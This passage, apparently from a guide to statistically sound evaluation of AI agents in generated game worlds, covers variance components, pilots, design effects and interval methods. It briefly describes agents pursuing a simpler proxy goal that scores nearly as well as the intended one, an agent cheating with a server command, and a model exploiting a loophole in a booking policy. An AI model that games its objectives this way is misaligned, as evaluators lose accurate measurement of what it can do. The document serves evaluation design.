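In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if an agent can do perfectly on the simpler goal and still fall short on the intended one, and non-distinguishing otherwise. They prove that if distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still come close to the best possible training score.

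Likewise, if test scores run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the test worlds is distinguishing, pursuing the simpler goal lowers an agent's average score by at most $\alpha$. If the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, a skilled agent that ignores coins can still score 98%. The evaluator should therefore report results on the distinguishing worlds separately, or build a test entirely from them.

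To test whether an agent can mine a diamond, the evaluator can make two copies of each world and remove the diamonds from every chest in one of them. An agent that can mine should still succeed in that copy, while an agent that depends on chests will fail. This test doesn't require an event log or prescribe the agent's moves.

### When the rule rejects a better route

The main objection to method criteria is that they can penalize an agent for using a legitimate method that the person who wrote them didn't anticipate. Google's developer guide *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* warns that a model may take an unexpected but entirely correct path on complex tasks. It recommends checking the outcome rather than enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls.

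*Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a flight-booking test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The model failed the test as written, but it got the customer a better result than the expected answer would have. The success criterion was too narrow if the test was meant to show that the model serves customers well, but the failure may have been deserved if the test was meant to show that the model keeps to the intent of the airline's policy.

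Games have many such routes. A Minecraft player who takes a diamond from a village chest has broken no rule and may have played better than one who spends an hour mining for it. Faldor and colleagues let their Gemini agents use any method that survival mode allows, and the agents climbed pillars of dirt and destroyed the crystals that heal the dragon by punching them. A criterion that required shooting the crystals with a bow, the usual human method, would have rejected that win.

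The objection holds for claims about outcomes but not for claims about methods. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can get a diamond, one from a chest counts as much as one from a mine, and the success rate should include the luck of finding a chest. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can search underground, a diamond from a chest is no evidence, even if taking it was sensible.

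Forbidding a method is different from requiring one. If an agent uses a server command to give itself a diamond, the run should fail under either kind of criterion. The task's rules should list forbidden methods, and the agent should know about them.

### Reporting successes by route

In most cases the evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of criterion. The same log can provide the overall success rate and a count of how each success came about. In the following invented example, two agents each play the same 200 worlds once, and the evaluator classifies each run by how the agent got its first diamond:

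| Route to the first diamond | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mined with its own iron pickaxe | 36 | 46 |
| Taken from a chest | 24 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 2 |
| All successes | 60 (30%) | 50 (25%) |

Agent A gets more diamonds, but agent B mines more of them. Readers who care about the outcome can use the bottom row, and those who care about mining can use the top one. If the table reported only the outcome criterion, readers wouldn't know that 40% of agent A's successes came from chests, while the method criterion alone would make agent A look worse at getting diamonds than it is.

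The top row still doesn't prove that B is the better miner. Agent A mined a diamond in 18% of its runs, but once it had found one in a chest, it had no reason to mine another. If those chests had been empty, it might have mined a diamond in some or all of the 24 runs. Its success rate without chest diamonds could therefore be between 18% and 30%, even before allowing for chance, while B's would be between 23% and 25%. To find out which is better, the evaluator has to run both agents in copies of the worlds with the chest diamonds removed.

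The evaluator should list the routes before the test and include a category for everything else. A success by an unexpected route then goes in that category, and someone can read the log and describe the route. If the evaluator relaxes a rule afterwards, the report should also give the count under the original rule.

It also helps to report how many different worlds each route succeeded in, especially when agents play each world several times. Suppose an agent plays 40 worlds five times each and takes 24 diamonds from chests. If all 24 come from five worlds that have a village beside the starting point, the result mostly reflects those worlds. If they come from 20 worlds, the agent is probably good at finding chests.

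## Splitting the variation between worlds, agents and chance

More worlds, training runs and replays each reduce a different kind of luck in an agent's score. Before adding any of these, it helps to know the variance components, meaning how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

The most complete example for small generated worlds is Reveron-Fonseca's study of agents that look for a red ball in a 7 by 7 grid.

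### Every agent on every map

Reveron-Fonseca compared an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from each step to the next, with an MLP, a neural network that has no memory and chooses its action only from what is in view. Both were trained from the same 30 seeds, which gave 60 agents. Every agent then played the same 64 test maps, which were not among its training maps, and replayed each map three times with fresh sampling seeds.

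Let $y_{smr}$ be 1 if the agent from training seed $s$ succeeds on map $m$ in replay $r$, and 0 if it fails. For each kind of network, the model is

$$y_{smr}=\mu+a_s+b_m+(ab)_{sm}+e_{smr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average success rate, and the other terms are departures from it:

| Term | Meaning | Variance for the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed, $a_s$ | Some trained agents are better than others on all maps | 0.0032 |
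| Map, $b_m$ | Some maps are harder for all agents | 0.0911 |
| Seed by map, $(ab)_{sm}$ | A map suits one trained agent better than another | 0.0184 |
| Noise, $e_{smr}$ | The same agent gets different results on the same map | 0.1313 |

The four variances add up to 0.244. A yes/no outcome with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.242 for the MLP's 58.7%, so the components account for all the variation. An evaluator can check any such analysis by comparing the sum of its components with $p(1-p)$.

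Replays of one agent on one map can differ only through noise, so their spread estimates the noise component directly. The other components need a correction, because even an average over many runs still contains some noise. With $S$ training seeds, $M$ maps and $R$ replays, the calculation starts from four mean squares:

$$\mathrm{MS}_E=\frac{\sum_{s,m,r}(y_{smr}-\bar y_{sm})^2}{SM(R-1)},\qquad \mathrm{MS}_{SM}=\frac{R\sum_{s,m}(\bar y_{sm}-\bar y_s-\bar y_m+\bar y)^2}{(S-1)(M-1)},$$

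$$\mathrm{MS}_S=\frac{MR\sum_s(\bar y_s-\bar y)^2}{S-1},\qquad \mathrm{MS}_M=\frac{SR\sum_m(\bar y_m-\bar y)^2}{M-1}.$$

In these formulas $\bar y_{sm}$ is one agent's average on one map, $\bar y_s$ is its average over all maps, $\bar y_m$ is a map's average over all agents, and $\bar y$ is the overall average. The estimates are then

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}=\mathrm{MS}_E,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}=\frac{\mathrm{MS}_{SM}-\mathrm{MS}_E}{R},$$

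$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=\frac{\mathrm{MS}_S-\mathrm{MS}_{SM}}{MR},\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{map}}=\frac{\mathrm{MS}_M-\mathrm{MS}_{SM}}{SR}.$$

Each subtraction removes the variation that would be present even if the component were zero. The estimate of a small component can be negative by chance, in which case Reveron-Fonseca reports it as zero.

The model adds its effects directly to the success rate, which works badly near 0% and 100% because an easy map can't add 20 points for an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalized linear mixed models, which can add the effects to the logarithm of the odds. These models are a better choice when successes are very rare, but the simpler additive model is easier to plan with.

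### What the components say about a design

The components give the variance of an average score for a design that nobody has run yet. For $n_s$ training seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ runs of each agent on each map, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m}.$$

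The last term applies only to claims about new maps and drops out for a claim about the fixed panel.

Noise is larger than the map component in the table, although Reveron-Fonseca calls the map the largest. Noise shrinks as the total number of runs grows, but the map term shrinks only as the number of maps grows. For the MLP on 64 maps, the map term is $0.0911/64=0.00142$, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so a claim about new maps is uncertain by at least 7.4 points either way, however many agents are trained.

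With the study's 30 seeds and one run per map, the other three terms add only 0.00018. The uncertainty in the MLP's score is about ±2.7 points for those 64 maps, but about ±7.9 points for the generator as a whole. A reader could easily mistake the narrower interval for the uncertainty across the whole generator.

Reducing the map term alone to ±5 points takes $0.0911/(0.05/1.96)^2$, or 140 maps. With one run per map, reducing the total to ±5 points takes 177 maps with 30 training seeds and about 320 with ten. With four seeds or fewer, no number of maps is enough, because the seed term alone exceeds ±5 points.

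### How many training seeds a comparison needs

The LSTM agents succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the MLP agents on 58.9%. The LSTM did better on 29 of the 30 training seeds and tied on the other. Since both networks played the same maps, Reveron-Fonseca could apply the model to the difference between them, seed by seed.

On the fixed panel, the gap for one training seed has a variance $V$ of about 0.013, or a standard deviation of 11.5 points. About a quarter of that variance is noise and the rest is real differences between training runs. The number of seeds that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the 5% significance level is

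$$n_s=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

This comes to 3 seeds for a 20-point gap, 11 for a 10-point gap and 43 for a 5-point gap. The project's initial three-seed pilot was therefore enough only for gaps of about 20 points or more. Playing each map three times instead of once reduces the number of seeds needed for a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36, because replays can't average out differences between training runs.

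The same runs are much less reliable for answering a yes/no question. Researchers often say that an agent has "acquired" a task once its success rate passes a threshold. In this study, a training run acquired the task when its success rate in two successive tests on 32 maps was at least 75% and at least 20 points above the rates of both the untrained agent and a random one. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM runs acquired the task and none of the MLP runs did.

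When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new sampling seeds, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Noise made up 76% of the variance in the verdict. To detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task, an evaluator would need 93 training seeds rather than 11. (The 76% is itself a rough figure. The interval for the real differences between seeds includes zero.)

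A threshold does this because it discards how far a score is from the cutoff. A run that scores 74% fails and one that scores 76% passes, though they are practically equal and a replay may swap them. Replays do help here, and three of them reduce the 93 seeds to 46. An evaluator who has the success rates should report them, and either omit the pass/fail verdict or treat it as a summary.

### A real gap with a different cause

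The LSTM's lead was far too large and too regular to be luck, but it could have several causes. Memory may help an agent find things it can't currently see. An LSTM can also use its memory to count steps, which an MLP can't do, and the LSTM in this comparison was nearly four times as large.

Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained further agents that differed in one respect at a time, for longer than before, and tested them on the sealed panel of 64 new maps. Some of them received the number of the current step as an extra input. The results are averages over 10 or 20 training seeds:

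| Agent | Without the step number | With the step number |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% | not tested |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| MLP of the LSTM's size | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| Small MLP | 61.9% | 90.7% |

A small network with no memory came within about five points of the LSTM when it was given the step number. The small MLP and the LSTM were 34 points apart on the seeds they shared. The step number accounts for 78% of that gap and network size for 9%. The remaining 13% may come from memory of the map, or just from tracking time more accurately.

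Time matters in this task because a run ends after 32 steps and the reward for the ball falls with every step, so the same view is worth more early in a run than late. During training, a network that can't track the step number has to average the early and late values, which probably gives it a poor signal about which actions were good. A simple statistical model could also predict the step number fairly accurately from the trained LSTM's memory.

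This explanation has been tested on only one task and one training method, and Reveron-Fonseca added several of the agents after seeing earlier results. But the most important comparison was planned in advance. Under that plan, memory would be credited only if the lead over the same-sized MLP with a clock was at least 15 points, and the lead was 3.3 points.

More training seeds would have made the estimate of the 25-point gap more precise without explaining its cause. An evaluator can use the variance components to judge whether a difference between two agents would appear again. To find out which ability produced the difference, the evaluator has to change the agents or the worlds, as with the moved coins in CoinRun.

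### Agents with only one set of weights

A language-model agent usually arrives as one finished model, so an evaluator can't average over its training seeds. The sources left are the agent, the world and chance during a run. For agent $i$ in world $w$ on run $r$, the model becomes

$$y_{iwr}=\mu+\alpha_i+b_w+(\alpha b)_{iw}+e_{iwr}.$$

The evaluator picked these agents on purpose, so $\alpha_i$, an agent's overall advantage, is a fixed number to estimate rather than a random draw. The world effect $b_w$ is how much easier or harder a world is for all of them. The world-by-agent effect $(\alpha b)_{iw}$ covers cases such as a dungeon that suits one agent's way of fighting. The noise $e_{iwr}$ includes randomness from the model's sampling and from events in the game.

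With a single agent, nobody can separate the world effect from the world-by-agent effect. Together they are the variance of that agent's success chances $p(w)$ from world to world, and noise is what is left:

$$\sigma_W^2=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(p(w)\bigr),\qquad \sigma_E^2=\operatorname{E}\bigl[p(w)(1-p(w))\bigr],\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_W^2}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_w n_r},$$

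for $n_w$ random worlds and $n_r$ runs in each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this formula and apply it to a simulated test of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The average score was 48%. The standard error was 2.0 points for those 20 tasks and 7.3 points for the population they came from. (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, from 2025, uses the names "data noise" and "prediction noise" for the two parts.)

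Take again the weak agent that succeeds 90% of the time in the easy fifth of worlds and 10% elsewhere. Its world component is $0.2\times0.8\times0.8^2=0.102$ and its noise component is 0.09. An evaluator with 200 runs to spend could divide them in several ways:

| Worlds | Runs in each | Standard error for the whole generator |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 40 | 5 | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 20 | 10.3 points |

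Every row has 200 runs, so noise contributes the same amount each time and only the world term changes. If a run in a new world takes no more resources than a repeat, one run in each of many worlds gives the most precise average. Repeats are the only way to learn how the agent's chances vary between worlds, so a test that also needs to measure this can repeat some of the worlds.

### The intraclass correlation

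The usual summary of the split is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between tasks or worlds:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation is 1 for an agent that always wins in some worlds and never wins in the others, and 0 for an agent with the same chance of winning in every world. For the weak agent above, it is 0.53.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it on two sets of questions that agents answer with tools such as web search. They ran most models 64 times on every question. On GAIA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning and tool use, values for GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, values for eight set-ups ranged from 0.50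 to 0.74.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher intraclass correlation as a sign that an agent is more consistent, and suggest trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. Their own results show that this can mislead. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable. But the published figures imply a within-question variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers to the same question varied about twice as much.

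The ratio rose because the questions differed far more in difficulty for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, which failed nearly all of them and so left little room for variation of any kind. An evaluator can also raise the intraclass correlation without changing the agent, by adding some trivial worlds and some impossible ones. It therefore makes sense to report the two components and the success rate alongside the ratio.

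The estimate also tends to be too high when there are few repeats. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between questions from each question's average score, which is still very noisy with only two runs. Subtracting $\hat\sigma_E^2/n_r$, as the estimators in the grid study do, removes most of this bias.

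### Current agents in generated worlds

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a benchmark of simulated scientific systems, is the closest match to a procedurally generated game among tests of current language models. It has 80 worlds generated from private seeds, four in each of 20 domains such as ecology and mechanics. An agent spends a limited budget on experiments, then writes a program to predict the results of experiments it has not seen. Nine models attempted every world once. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the others each solved between 17 and 24.

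Difficulty shared by all agents accounted for 53% of the variance in a single agent's outcomes, and most of this came from differences between domains rather than between worlds in the same domain. Another 6% came from agents being better in some domains than in others. The remaining 41% was specific to one agent in one world, and a single run can't show whether that agent would get the same result in that world again.

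Ji and colleagues therefore ran four of the models two more times, two of them on all 80 worlds and the leading two on 20:

| Models | Solved again after a first success | Solved after a first failure | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 6% | 0.66 and 0.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 30% | 0.45 and 0.55 |

The stronger models have lower intraclass correlations, mainly because their success rates are near 50%, where a yes/no outcome varies most. A failure by one of them is weaker evidence about the world, since they solved nearly a third of the worlds they had failed at first.

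Three runs in each of 27 worlds gave a success rate with 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of one run in each of 80 worlds, though the total number of runs was about the same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar pattern on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used a pilot to decide between new questions, new prompt wordings and repeats.

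Repeating tasks can barely improve the estimate of an agent's average success rate. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a desktop computer five times each. It solved 42 of them every time, two of them four times, and six never. By the formula above, about 93% of the variance lies between tasks, so the 250 runs give only a slightly more precise estimate of its success rate on new tasks than one run per task would. On the programming tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues repeated, many more outcomes changed from run to run. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the split measured for one benchmark or agent holds for another.

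### Noise from the machine

Some of an agent's apparent inconsistency comes from the servers that run it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines servers that store and reuse earlier computations to save time. In several configurations, this reuse changed the agent's actions in most runs, though different sequences of actions often lead to the same score.

Scoring can also add noise, especially when it measures speed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make existing software run faster, took the programs that GPT-6 Astra had written in three runs and scored them again without changes. Scoring noise accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, but with only three runs, the interval for that share ran from almost none to all of it.

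Such effects at least show up as variation between repeats, but if each agent always runs on its own set-up, a difference between the set-ups doesn't. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared six settings for memory and processing power on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents do tasks through a computer's command line. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same, and the settings ranged from strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

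Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but did not clearly change the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the score by almost 4. These higher limits changed the task by letting agents solve it with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

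On SWE-bench, which demands less of the computer, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

The set-up is another term in the model. If all runs share a set-up, its effect becomes part of $\mu$, and repeating the runs makes the score more precise but does not reveal that effect. To measure it, the evaluator has to run the same worlds under a second set-up. The same applies to the harness. Messing counts a different harness as a different version of the prompt, so the harness's effect is part of the prompt's variance. For a comparison, it is usually simplest to give both agents the same machine, limits and harness, and to report all three.

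### Using a pilot to plan the test

A pilot is a small trial run before the main test to estimate the components of variation. For a language-model agent, the evaluator draws some development worlds by the same rule as the final worlds and runs the agent a few times in each.

Suppose an agent plays 20 worlds four times each. It wins all four runs in 4 worlds, three runs in 2 worlds, two in 2, one in 4 and none in 8, which makes 30 wins in 80 runs. The sample variance within a world is 0.25 after one or three wins, 0.33 after two, and zero after none or four. Its average over the 20 worlds, 0.108, estimates $\sigma_E^2$. The variance of the 20 world averages is 0.161, which still contains a quarter of the noise, so

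$$\hat\sigma_W^2=0.161-\frac{0.108}{4}=0.134.$$

A standard error of 4 points on the main test requires about 150 worlds with one run each, from $(0.134+0.108)/0.04^2$. With four runs per world, it requires about 100 worlds and 400 runs.

Fewer worlds can still be the cheaper choice if each takes work to prepare, for example because a person has to check that it can be solved. If preparing a world costs $c_w$ and a run costs $c_r$, the best number of runs per world is

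$$n_r=\sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_W^2}},$$

rounded to a whole number of at least one. If a world costs as much as five runs, the pilot's figures give $\sqrt{5\times0.108/0.134}$, or two runs per world. With a budget worth 700 runs, the standard error would be about 4.3 points with two runs per world and 4.6 with either one or four, so a rough estimate of the components is good enough.

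When researchers train the agents themselves, the pilot should run agents from a few training seeds in every world and replay each combination. If most of the variation comes from the training seeds, the researchers should train more agents. If most of it is noise, as with the acquisition verdict, they can replay saved agents instead, which is much faster. In the grid study, training an MLP took 4.7 minutes and replaying all its saved versions took about one minute.

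A pilot should include more than three or four worlds. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested pilots on mathematics problems built from templates, where many problems share one template, much as many runs share one world. Qiu used the pilots to predict how much a score would vary if the evaluator drew 100 problems from only ten templates. Predictions from pilots with 15 templates were mostly within 16% of the measured value, while those from pilots with six ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. Qiu recommends at least 15 templates.

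A pilot of that size may use more model calls than it saves. Qiu's pilot used 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so it was worthwhile only if several evaluations could use the result. Earlier results on the same benchmark can replace the pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, published results from three other agents predicted the variation for a typical new agent about as well as results from ten, though individual agents differed a good deal from the typical one.

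The pilot runs can also count towards the final score if they use the same agent and a random draw from the same worlds. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) explains that combining the pilot's average with the later one introduces no bias if the evaluator fixes the weights beforehand. Choosing the weights after seeing both averages would let a lucky pilot inflate the score.

The main weakness of a small pilot is that it may miss rare easy worlds. If it does, it will underestimate the world component, and the main test will be too small. For a goal that the agent seldom reaches, the evaluator should therefore plan for a larger world component than the pilot estimates.

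## Error bars and fair comparisons when runs share worlds

Runs in the same world share its map, starting point and loot, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and a repeat adds less information than a run in a new world. Ignoring this is probably the most common statistical mistake in procedurally generated benchmarks. For example, an agent might play ten worlds five times each and have its error bar calculated as if it had played 50 worlds.

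The extreme case is a test with a single world. *Leaderboard*, an experimental ranking of small language models in a dungeon game, gives each agent ten minutes to collect gold and lists its best score from five runs, all on seed 0. Rog-O-Matic, a hand-written program, scored 923, and the best language model scored 23. Three other models each had a best score of exactly 5, possibly because they picked up the same pile of gold. The choice of dungeon can hardly explain the gap between 923 and 23, but it could explain the gap between 23 and 5, and more runs on seed 0 wouldn't show whether it does.

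### What fifty runs are worth

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 50 runs, or 40%. Suppose also that the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variance that lies between worlds, is 0.5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had values close to this in the generated worlds of Unsatz. If the 50 runs were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/50}$, or 6.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be ±14 points.

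With $n_w$ worlds and $m$ runs in each, the variance components from the previous section give a larger figure:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_W^2}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_w m}=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n_w m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be if every run had its own world. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective number of runs:

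$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n_w m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here the design effect is $1+4\times0.5=3$, so the 50 runs give as much information as about 17 runs, each in a different world. The 95% interval grows from ±14 to ±24 points.

Extra repeats soon stop helping. If the agent played each of the ten worlds 100 times, the effective number of runs would be 19.8, and no number of repeats could raise it above $n_w/\rho$, which is 20.

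Question-answering tests have the same problem when several questions refer to one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping related questions in the calculation could more than triple the standard error on popular tests.

Sometimes records are dependent because of how a program counts them. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, a Google DeepMind and Kaggle platform where language models play ten different games against each other. To save matches, its scheduler requests fewer between two models once it is sufficiently certain which is better. In the two team games, the scheduler counted each match as four records, which overstated the savings for those games.

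If the claim is only about these ten worlds, the between-world term drops out. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.12/50}$, or 4.9 points, and the interval is ±10 points. The naive ±14 is therefore too narrow for a claim about the generator and too wide for a claim about these ten worlds.

### Calculating an interval over worlds

The evaluator doesn't need to know $\rho$ to get this right. It is enough to average the runs within each world and then treat each world's average as one observation. In an invented example, two agents each play the same ten worlds five times:

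| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, agent A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Wins, agent B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Difference | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +9 |

Agent A's ten averages (40%, 20%, 40% and so on) have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation $s$ of 33 points. A t interval is

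$$\bar y\pm t_{n_w-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_w}},$$

where $t$ is 2.26 for ten worlds. It replaces the usual 1.96 because ten observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Agent A's interval is 50% ± 24 points, compared with ±14 if the evaluator treats the 50 runs as independent.

The alternative is a bootstrap. A program draws ten worlds from the ten with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the mean of their averages. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. The program has to keep all the runs from a world together, because drawing single runs would repeat the original mistake of treating runs from the same world as independent.

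In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure for their main results in small grid worlds. In their method, a language model writes a program that simulates the world, and the agent uses it to plan. They ran the method with ten seeds and tested each run in three episodes. The three episodes from each run aren't independent, so they averaged them before drawing from the ten averages.

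In the same study, the intervals for the puzzle game MineSweeper treat all 30 test episodes as independent observations. If the correlation within a seed were 0.5, the design effect would be 2, and the intervals should be about 40% wider.

A bootstrap can also keep the list of tasks fixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends one that resamples runs separately within each game, for benchmarks where each agent is trained only a few times. With worlds in place of games, this gives an interval for the panel, which would be too narrow for a claim about the generator.

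They also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores so that a few extreme runs can't dominate. This works well for points in Atari games but badly for rare successes. An agent that wins 20% of its runs would get an interquartile mean of zero, because all its wins are in the top quarter.

### Few worlds, or hardly any successes

A bootstrap over a handful of worlds gives intervals that are too narrow, because so few worlds rarely show the generator's full variety. For averages that roughly follow a bell curve, the bootstrap interval is about 18% narrower than the t interval with ten worlds and about 37% narrower with five. The t interval works better for small samples, but it assumes a bell curve, which success rates near 0% or 100% don't follow.

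Six and colleagues chose the bootstrap because many of their rates were close to 0% or 100%, and it does keep the interval within that range. But if an agent fails in every world, every resample also contains only failures, and both the bootstrap and the t interval run from 0% to 0%, which would imply certainty that the agent can never succeed.

Other methods handle these cases when the agent plays each world once:

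| Method | 95% interval for 0 wins in 20 worlds | 95% interval for 1 win in 20 worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Exact binomial | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The exact binomial interval contains every success rate that a test at the 5% level would not reject. It is cautious, and usually somewhat wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is an approximation that works well even for small samples:

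$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior belief about the success rate, here that all rates are equally likely, and updates it with the results. The choice among these three matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that normal intervals are too narrow in small evaluations, and recommend alternatives such as Bayesian intervals.

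These interval formulas all assume independent runs. When runs repeat worlds, the evaluator can put the effective number of runs into the Wilson formula. For a 40% success rate and 17 effective runs, the interval is about 21% to 63%. Another option is a Bayesian model in which each world's success chance comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The model estimates the distribution's shape along with its mean.

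If an agent fails all 50 runs across ten worlds, however, the results contain no information about $\rho$. The safe choice is to count ten worlds instead of 50 runs, which gives an upper limit of 31% on the success rate. Treating the 50 runs as independent would give 7%.

### Five dungeons per model

Language models' early NetHack results show that a few seeds can establish little. For the BALROG benchmark in 2024, Paglieri and colleagues tested each model on five NetHack games. They converted the hero's dungeon depth and experience into a score, the chance that a human player who had got that far would go on to win, with 0% for starting the game and 100% for winning it.

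BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* lists averages and standard errors for models that played from text. The last column adds the t interval for five games:

| Model | Average progress | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1.57% ± 0.40 | 0.5% to 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.37% ± 0.37 | −0.7% to 1.4% |
| o1-mini | 0.36% ± 0.24 | −0.3% to 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31% ± 0.31 | −0.6% to 1.2% |
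| GPT-4o mini | 0% ± 0 | 0% to 0% |

GPT-4o's average equals its standard error. This happens when one run out of $n$ scores $x$ and the others score 0, because both numbers are then $x/n$. So GPT-4o probably scored about 1.85% in one dungeon and 0% in the other four. Its t interval extends below zero, although a negative score is impossible.

GPT-4o mini's score is uncertain despite its "± 0". By the exact binomial interval, a model that makes no progress in five dungeons could still have up to a 52% chance of making some in the next one.

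The result for the leader, o1-preview, was less fragile, because at least four of its five runs must have made progress. Those runs add up to 7.85%, and no single run by any model scored more than about 2.4%. That best run came from Gemini 1.5 Pro when it also received images, and its score is implied by the model's average of 0.48% ± 0.48. o1-preview led GPT-4o by 1.20 points, with a t interval from about −0.1 to 2.5 if we treat the two models' runs as independent. It was probably the better player, but five games each didn't quite establish this at the usual 5% level.

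BALROG's other games had more runs. Paglieri and colleagues tested models 5 to 25 times on each task, and one game had 40 separate puzzles. However, the error bars may treat runs on the same task as independent. In MiniHack, a set of small tasks built with NetHack's software, GPT-4o scored 10% ± 4.74 percentage points. That error matches $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/40}$, the standard error for 40 independent runs, which would fit eight versions of the tasks with five seeds each.

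But GPT-4o completed only some of the runs in two kinds of corridor task. If its four wins were split evenly between two of the eight versions, the standard error would be 4.3 points for those eight versions and 6.5 points for a claim about new tasks of the same sort.

More runs have since made NetHack comparisons much clearer. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) used the same progress measure and ran GPT-5 for 32 games in each of two conditions. The model chose every basic action in one, and chose among ready-made skills, such as exploring a level, in the other.

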